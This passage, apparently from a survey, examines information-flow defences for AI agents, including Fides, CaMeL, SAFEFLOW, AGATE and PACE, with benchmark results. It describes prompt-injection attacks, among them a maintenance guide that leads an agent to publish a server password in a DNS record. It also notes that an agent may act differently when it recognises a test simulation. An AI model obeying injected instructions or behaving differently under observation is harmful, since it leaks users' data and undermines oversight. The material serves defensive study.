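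Xu's tasks were also synthetic, and some of the models were old by late 2026. An earlier version of the test was flawed. Two language models had approved all 40 scenarios, but the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a judge could do well without understanding the scenarios. Xu rebuilt the test to choose the leaked value at random and withdrew several findings.

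Two runs of an agent may also take different numbers of steps. The assistant might read the calendar once before making an offer in one run and twice in the other. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) notes that comparing events over time requires aligning the runs at least at their Low events, with any number of High events in between. For the scheduling assistant, that means comparing the offers in the two runs, even if they occur at different steps.

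An auditor who controls the agent's random choices can also rule out randomness as a cause of differences between runs. *CascadeLedger* (2026) does this for systems that pay several language models for answers. The auditor replays a run with the same random seed and visible information, but changes one hidden item, such as an answer the system hasn't paid for yet. If the system chooses a different next action before it has legitimately received that item, it must have used the hidden information, even if its log shows no access.

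An auditor can't safely repeat runs of an agent that sends real emails or payments, so the auditor needs a simulated environment. An agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently there. Xu warns that these comparisons certify only the runs the auditor tried, not the agent's general disposition.

### Removing the choice or the secret

The scheduling leak is easier to prevent than to detect. If the component that writes the offer receives only the free and busy slots, its offer can't depend on the reasons. Pandey and colleagues compare this to secure multi-execution, where the Low copy of a program never receives the secret. Withholding the reasons requires an extra run of the model and prevents the assistant from using them helpfully, such as by leaving time after an interview.

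Another option is to remove the assistant's freedom to choose by requiring it to offer the earliest free slot. The free slots then determine the offer, so the reasons can't influence it. Like the rule "the Low output is always 0", which kept h secret, this is a rule about single runs, and a monitor can enforce it by working out the earliest free slot itself. But the rule would also block a harmless assistant that always offers the latest free slot. It would also have to specify the rest of the message, because an assistant could always offer the earliest slot and still add "sorry, it's a busy week" only when there is an interview.

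## How much do defences that follow information through the run recover?

The office agent's command to email notes.txt did not show that the file contained the list of redundancies. *Taint tracking* attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label to everything computed from it, so a check on the email can depend on what the agent read two steps earlier. Several defences for agents have used this method since 2025. They can stop an agent from sending out private data that it has copied or summarised, but they also block harmless work and do not guarantee protection against leaks like the room booking.

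### Labels in a single run

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data two labels. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether the data come from a trusted source. The second label defends against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page it will read.

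When the agent computes something from several pieces of data, the labels combine cautiously:

```
who may read the result:   only people who may read all the inputs
is the result trusted?     only if all the inputs are trusted
```

Suppose the office agent reads the list of redundancies, which only the manager and Dana from personnel may read. It also reads the agenda, which the manager, Ben and Carla may read, and then summarises both files:

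| Step | Who may read the data |
|---|---|
| The manager makes a request | Everyone |
| The agent reads the list of redundancies | Manager, Dana |
| The agent reads the agenda | Manager, Ben, Carla |
| The agent writes a summary of both | Manager |
| The agent proposes to email the summary to Ben and Carla | Test fails |

The test fails because Ben and Carla are not among the summary's permitted readers. Saving the summary as notes.txt first would not help, since the file would keep the summary's label. The test would also fail if the summary mentioned only the agenda, because Fides treats a language model's output as if it depended on all of its input. It does this because it is hard to tell which parts the model used.

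As with the high water mark, the state now includes the relevant history. The test uses only the proposed action and its labels, but those labels depend on everything the agent has read.

Whether Fides would really stop this email depends on the policy. It has two basic rules for actions:

1. *Trusted action*: only trusted data influenced the decision to act.
2. *Permitted flow*: every recipient may read the data.

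*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that lets a tool send data out if the action meets either rule. The reasoning is that if no outsider could have influenced the email, the user presumably wanted it. Both files in the example came from inside the company, so the email would meet the first rule and the team would receive the list. The policy protects against attackers but not against an agent's own carelessness. A company would have to require the second rule to stop the office agent.

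### Label creep

The cautious rule becomes more restrictive as the run goes on. Once private data enter the conversation that the model works from, everything the model writes afterwards counts as private, a problem called *label creep*. After reading the list of redundancies, the office agent could not even tell the team that the printer was working again. Untrusted data cause the same problem, because one email from outside makes every later decision untrusted.

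Costa and colleagues measured the cost on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo. They compared a basic agent, which puts everything it reads into one conversation, with Fides, which keeps untrusted data out of the conversation where possible. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Basic agent, no tests | Basic agent, with tests | Fides, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
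| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is an exception because many of its tasks use tools that the policy permits even after the agent has read untrusted data. In the other three groups, the tests cut the basic agent's success by at least half, and Fides recovered part of the loss.

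With the tests, no injected instructions succeeded against either the basic agent or Fides, once Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy allowed. Without the tests, 152 succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against Fides. So the tests provide the security, and keeping data out of the conversation mainly reduces the number of useful actions that the tests block.

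These results used GPT-4o and are now mostly of historical interest. They also concern creep from untrusted data. Costa and colleagues did not hide any data on the grounds of confidentiality, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent could still do after reading private files.

### Keeping data away from the planner

Fides separates the model that chooses actions, the *planner*, from a second model that reads untrusted text and can't use any tools. Simon Willison had proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "Dual LLM pattern". If a user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague, the run looks like this:

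```
read three emails                        → store them as A
ask the isolated model to summarise A    → store the summary as B
send B to the colleague
```

The planner handles the names A and B but never sees the text, so an instruction hidden in an email can't make it choose another recipient. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the isolated model to return nothing. B carries A's labels, so the system can check whether the colleague may read B.

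Some tasks require the planner to use information from the data. If the user says "create an event if anyone has asked for a meeting", the planner's next step depends on whether anyone has. Fides can query the isolated model, restrict its answer to yes or no, and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then accept the answer, because one bit is unlikely to carry an attack.

This feature has its own composition problem for confidentiality. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possible secrets, but combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label is the same after twenty answers as after one. This follows from the definitions; Costa and colleagues did not include the feature in their experiments. A counter like `spent` could limit how much the answers reveal in total.

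The planner can also open a variable and read its full contents, but the conversation then takes on the contents' labels. This makes more tasks possible but leads to more blocked actions later.

### What Fides guarantees

Costa and colleagues prove that taint tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. In words, and for a model that always responds in the same way to the same input, the definition is:

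```
let g be the combined effect of the actions the agent took with data d
for every d′ that agrees with d on all Low data:
    g(d) and g(d′) agree on all Low data
```

The definition of explicit secrecy keeps the agent's actions fixed and changes only the data. Suppose the list of redundancies has twelve names, so the agent books the large room. Then g is "book the large room", which puts the same entry in the calendar whatever the list contains, so the booking satisfies explicit secrecy. Under noninterference, the agent would also choose again after the list changed, which would reveal that its choice of room leaks information about the list.

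The guarantee does not prevent implicit flows, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. They consider noninterference too restrictive because enforcing it would essentially require banning every action visible to Low users after any action that may read High data.

The label test can be stricter than the guarantee. If the agent reads the list and then writes "large room" into a booking command, the words carry the list's label. A policy that covers the calendar would block that booking and every harmless booking made after reading the list. But if each room has its own command with nothing to fill in, the permitted-flow rule has no data to test.

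### Newer measurements

Kolluri and colleagues re-evaluated Fides with newer models and a different measure of overhead. Many deployed agents already ask a person to approve each consequential action. A label test can reduce these interruptions, because the person needs to review only the actions that fail it.

Prudentia is an agent built on Fides, but its planner is given the labels and policies. Before opening a variable, the planner must state its reason and its next step. It can also prompt the user to *endorse* untrusted data, which changes the label to trusted. If an email lists ten errands, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But if the user endorses a malicious email by mistake, all ten actions go ahead.

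With GPT-5, the newest model they tested, the AgentDojo results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks about every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, asks only if the label test fails | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

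Prudentia needed far fewer approvals than Fides and completed about as many tasks. Fewer requests may also make approvals more reliable, since people tend to stop reading requests carefully when they get many.

The improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for Fides, and needed about three times as many approvals. Prudentia also uses more computation. A banking task with GPT-4o cost an average of about 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 cents for Fides and 3.9 cents for Prudentia, although Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce costs.

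They counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the person would always approve. They also assumed that the person would recognise and stop any attack that reached them, which is optimistic if the attacker can influence how the approval request looks.

Endorsement applies only to untrusted data. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for private data because whether a disclosure is appropriate often depends on the situation. An agent that has read a private file therefore still has to ask about each disclosure the policy doesn't allow.

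### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, which separates the planner from the data more strictly. The planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the policy before each tool call. As in Fides, an isolated model handles untrusted text.

Kolluri and colleagues explain that a plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return, whereas the planner in Fides can inspect those results. An instruction in an email therefore can't add a step to CaMeL's plan. But CaMeL also can't carry out a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list", because the planner would have to read the list to know which tools to use. According to Kolluri and colleagues, strict policies in Fides and CaMeL reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

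*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python because the language's flexible types and error handling make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow. For example, if an error occurs only for some private values, a missing output can reveal information about those values. The paper proposes a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

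Fixing the plan in advance would make the scheduling leak harder but not impossible. The planner would never see the calendar, so the interview couldn't affect its choice of slot. But if the plan has an isolated model read the whole calendar and suggest a slot, the interview could affect that model's choice. Any suggestion would carry the calendar's label, so the policy would have to either block every suggestion or let the leaking one through.

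### RTBAS and SAFEFLOW

Another way to reduce label creep is to estimate which inputs the model used. RTBAS, a system that Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this in two ways. One analyses the model's *attention*, a measure of how strongly it draws on each part of its input, and the other asks a language model to judge. If the office agent's message about the printer didn't draw on the list of redundancies, RTBAS can leave off the private label. This allows useful actions that the cautious rule would block, but a wrong estimate can remove a label that should have stayed, so RTBAS loses the cautious rule's guarantee.

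An earlier method by Siddiqui and colleagues is safer because the model writes its response again from only the inputs that mattered, so it can't copy from the others. But the choice of which inputs to keep may still depend on private data.

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead changes labels during the run. It labels each user, agent, environment and piece of data with a single number that stands for both trust and sensitivity. A verifier can change the number if a strict rule would block useful work, and the system logs each change and its justification. But one number can't describe a document that is both public and trustworthy, such as a published price list.

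Li and colleagues tested SAFEFLOW with ten models on 332 scenarios involving misleading web pages, applications and operating systems. The models acted unsafely in 56% to 79% of scenarios without SAFEFLOW and in none with it. With SAFEFLOW, they also completed 92% to 99% of tasks correctly. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, and Li and colleagues designed both the defence and the scenarios. They acknowledge that SAFEFLOW's labels and logs slow each step.

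The verifier in these tests was a language model, so SAFEFLOW's protection is only as reliable as that model's decisions. Protection depends heavily on correct relabelling, as in System Z. If the verifier wrongly lowered the payroll's sensitivity, the later disclosure would look permitted.

Pandey and colleagues' comparison of guardrails includes all four systems. Their ratings by type of harm are:

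| Harm | RTBAS | CaMeL | Fides and SAFEFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action outside the user's task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of labelled data for the wrong purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data from a forbidden source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One disclosure without consent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use of delegated authority without a new check | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several disclosures that together exceed consent | No | No | Yes |
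| Labelled data that reach a public output | No | No | Yes, with false alarms |
| Choice that depends on a private reason | No | No | No |

The last row follows from Pandey and colleagues' theorem, but the others are less certain. They placed the systems on a ladder and credited each with everything a monitor on its rung could detect. Fides therefore gets credit for adding up disclosures, although its basic rules judge each action separately and it would need an extra counter to do this. RTBAS gets no credit for keeping labelled data out of public outputs, although that is a central use of taint tracking.

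### Tracking authority as well as data

A label shows where data came from, but not whether anyone authorised the agent to use the data in a particular way. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" from a local file into a DNS record, part of the public directory of internet addresses. The value is really a password for the server. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but anyone who can read the record can now read the password.

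AGATE checks separately whether someone with authority approved the action and whether the data may leave, so permission to update DNS records doesn't include permission to put a password in one. An approval covers one exact request, expires, and works only a limited number of times. Only the operator's settings and real approval events can grant authority, so a sentence in a document saying that the manager has approved something doesn't count.

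AGATE tracks data by storing fingerprints of short passages the agent has read and looking for them in outgoing requests. This avoids some label creep, because reading a private file doesn't automatically mark the next message as private. But AGATE misses data that the agent has changed so much that the fingerprints no longer match, and in one test an attack succeeded by rewriting a parameter. It also raised false alarms when the agent reused text legitimately. In six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, it denied at least one request.

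Zhang and colleagues' defence makes decisions without depending on a language model and records the grounds for each. They wanted its verdict on a harmful result to stay the same however an attacker divides the work into steps, but they say their experiments don't prove that it does.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks authority and data just before each tool call, and explains why reviewing a skill before an agent installs it is not enough. Suppose an email skill's code sends whatever text the model writes. The skill's written instructions could tell the model to use a fixed template or to include a password. The code is identical in both cases, so a code review can't distinguish them.

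PACE keeps a graph of where the data in a run came from and searches it for paths from protected or untrusted data to a dangerous effect. If it finds one, it looks for the least disruptive way to cut the path, often by blocking the call. A second check compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorised. PACE also detects some encoded copies of protected data, but it can miss paraphrases, translations and scattered fragments.

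Its designers distinguish the version with a guarantee from the version they tested. The guarantee covers only the paths and effects the system represents, and it holds only if the final action keeps the cut in place. The tested version could restore a blocked call if the second check approved it, or repair a call without checking it again.

That version had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons across eight benchmarks and tied for the lowest in 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. In a small test, attackers who adapted to the defence achieved none of 30 unauthorised goals. These are good results for a defence that interferes so little with useful work, but they don't measure the guaranteed version, which could block more. The designers use noninterference as a standard of comparison and don't claim to achieve it.

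### When do separate controls compose?

A company may combine several of these defences, with one program tracking data, another approving actions and a third carrying them out. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) ask what the programs must pass to one another for the whole chain to be secure. They work at ZAST.AI and evaluate its system.

In one example, a control approves a payment of 5,000 to "merchant 9". A second program must replace that name with a bank account number, but a fault makes it insert an attacker's account. The program then signs the result. At the final control, the signature is valid, the kind of action is permitted and the amount is right, but the control has no proof that the account belongs to merchant 9.

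Zheng and Yang describe four ways in which such facts go wrong between controls:

- A program drops a fact, such as the source of an address.
- A program adds authority that nobody granted.
- Someone reuses an approval for a different person, task or recipient.
- Someone uses an approval again, or after it has expired.

Their solution gives each program a contract that lists what the program assumes about its input, what it guarantees about its output, which facts it must preserve, and which changes it may make with proof. The programs compose if each one's guarantees meet the next one's assumptions. The chain must also start from a real grant of authority, end with an approval for the exact action, and leave no other route to the same effect. In the payment example, a trusted directory would have to certify the account number.

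This kind of composition is easier than McCullough's problem because its requirement, that a payment have a complete chain of evidence, concerns a single run. A control can therefore check it before the payment takes effect. The contracts don't guarantee that the agent's choices are independent of a secret, and Zheng and Yang exclude arbitrary covert channels from their claims.

The system let no harmful action through in 2,560 simulated attacks covering 32 kinds of fault, while the best of the incomplete combinations let through 65.6% of the attacks. All 700 harmless tasks finished automatically, and the system referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision. The complete process took about 7 milliseconds per action.

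But Zheng and Yang chose the faults themselves and built the system to catch them. The results show that the system works as designed, but they don't measure how often it would stop real attacks. The larger practical burden may be defining the contracts and making sure no action bypasses them.

### Judging the whole sequence

A system could give a language model the whole run and ask whether the actions together are acceptable, instead of attaching labels. OpenAI wrote in general terms about monitoring sequences of actions in a July 2026 post about models that work on long tasks.

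Such a judge could detect that an agent copied a sensitive file into a repository and later opened the repository to everyone. It could also recognise a paraphrased secret that AGATE's fingerprints would miss. But it has to read a growing record, which may include text from an attacker, and it isn't guaranteed to detect the connection. The limit on single runs also still applies, so the judge doesn't solve the problem of the scheduling assistant.

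Checking some whole-run rules doesn't require a language model. Costa and colleagues point out that Fides could easily record all labelled actions and test rules about their order or number. This would combine taint tracking with policies such as read-then-write or a limit on total disclosure. Someone would still have to write each rule in advance, whereas a language model might recognise a harm that nobody had anticipated.

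### Using only permitted data

Withholding the private reasons is still the most reliable defence against the scheduling leak, despite its drawbacks. But it also matters who prepares the permitted data.

Suppose one language model reads the full calendar and passes a list of suitable slots to a second, which writes the offer. The first model could leave out slot 10 because of the interview, and the second would then leak the reason without having seen it. An ordinary program that marks each slot "free" or "busy" avoids this, because its output depends only on whether the slot has an entry.

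The model that writes the offer also needs to start with no memory of earlier tasks. If it read the full calendar yesterday while preparing the user's travel plans and still has those notes in memory, the interview can still influence its choice, even if it receives only a list of free slots today.
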